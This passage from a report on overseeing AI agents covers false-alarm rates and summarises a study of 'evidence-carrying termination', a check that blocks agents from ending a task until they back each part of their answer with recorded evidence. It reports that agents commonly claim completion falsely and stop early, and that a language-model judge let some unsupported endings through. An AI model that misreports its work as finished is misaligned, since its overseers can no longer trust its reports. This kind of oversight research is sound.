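A false alarm rate of 5% requires 59 runs, and a rate of 1 in 20,000 requires about 60,000. These figures assume that future runs resemble those used for the calculation, and the thresholds that failed on new tasks show how easily that assumption can be wrong.

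### Asking an agent to prove that it has finished

An overseer can also check a run when the agent tries to end it. This requires no forecast, and it addresses the false claims of completion that are common among agents that stop early. *When May an Agent Stop?* (Liu, 2026) tests evidence-carrying termination, a method that lets an agent declare a task complete only if it supports each part of its answer with recorded evidence.

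Suppose the task is to report how much a shop's sales rose between two months. The method works as follows:

1. Before the run, someone lists what the answer must contain, which shop and dates it must cover, and which calculations the agent may use.
2. During the run, the software records the result of every tool the agent uses.
3. When the agent wants to finish, it states its answer, the records that support it and the calculation that produced it.
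4. A program checks that nothing is missing, that the records exist and cover the right shop and dates, and that repeating the calculation gives the same answer.
5. If any check fails, the agent has to continue.

Liu compared evidence-carrying termination with a stopping controller based on an existing agent system, using artificial tasks such as looking up values and comparing periods. In 66 runs for each method, the agent started with incomplete or faulty evidence. It ended 40 of these runs without proper support when using the controller, and none when using evidence-carrying termination.

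The zero is partly built into the test, since the program blocks the kind of unsupported ending that Liu counted. A strict check could also reach zero by never letting an agent finish, so the completion results are more informative. Including another 66 runs that started with all the evidence they needed, agents still reached a supported answer in 97 of 132 runs, compared with 92 with the controller.

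A language model that judged the full record did worse on both measures. It allowed 18 of the 66 unsupported endings and wrongly blocked the ending in 21 of the 66 runs that already had all their evidence.

With the extra checks, each run took an average of 0.9 more turns, 4,653 more tokens and 2.3 more seconds than with the controller, and cost about a quarter of a cent more. In 35 of the 132 runs, the agent did not reach a supported answer within its limit of four decisions and three tool calls.

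The method shows that an answer follows from the recorded evidence, but that evidence can be wrong. The method also depends on a complete list of requirements. The agents that arranged patients' care often failed because they did not discover every necessary step, and a check like this would catch such a failure only if the list included the missing step. Writing a complete list is easier for a sales figure than for an open-ended research or programming task, where part of the work is finding out what a complete answer requires.
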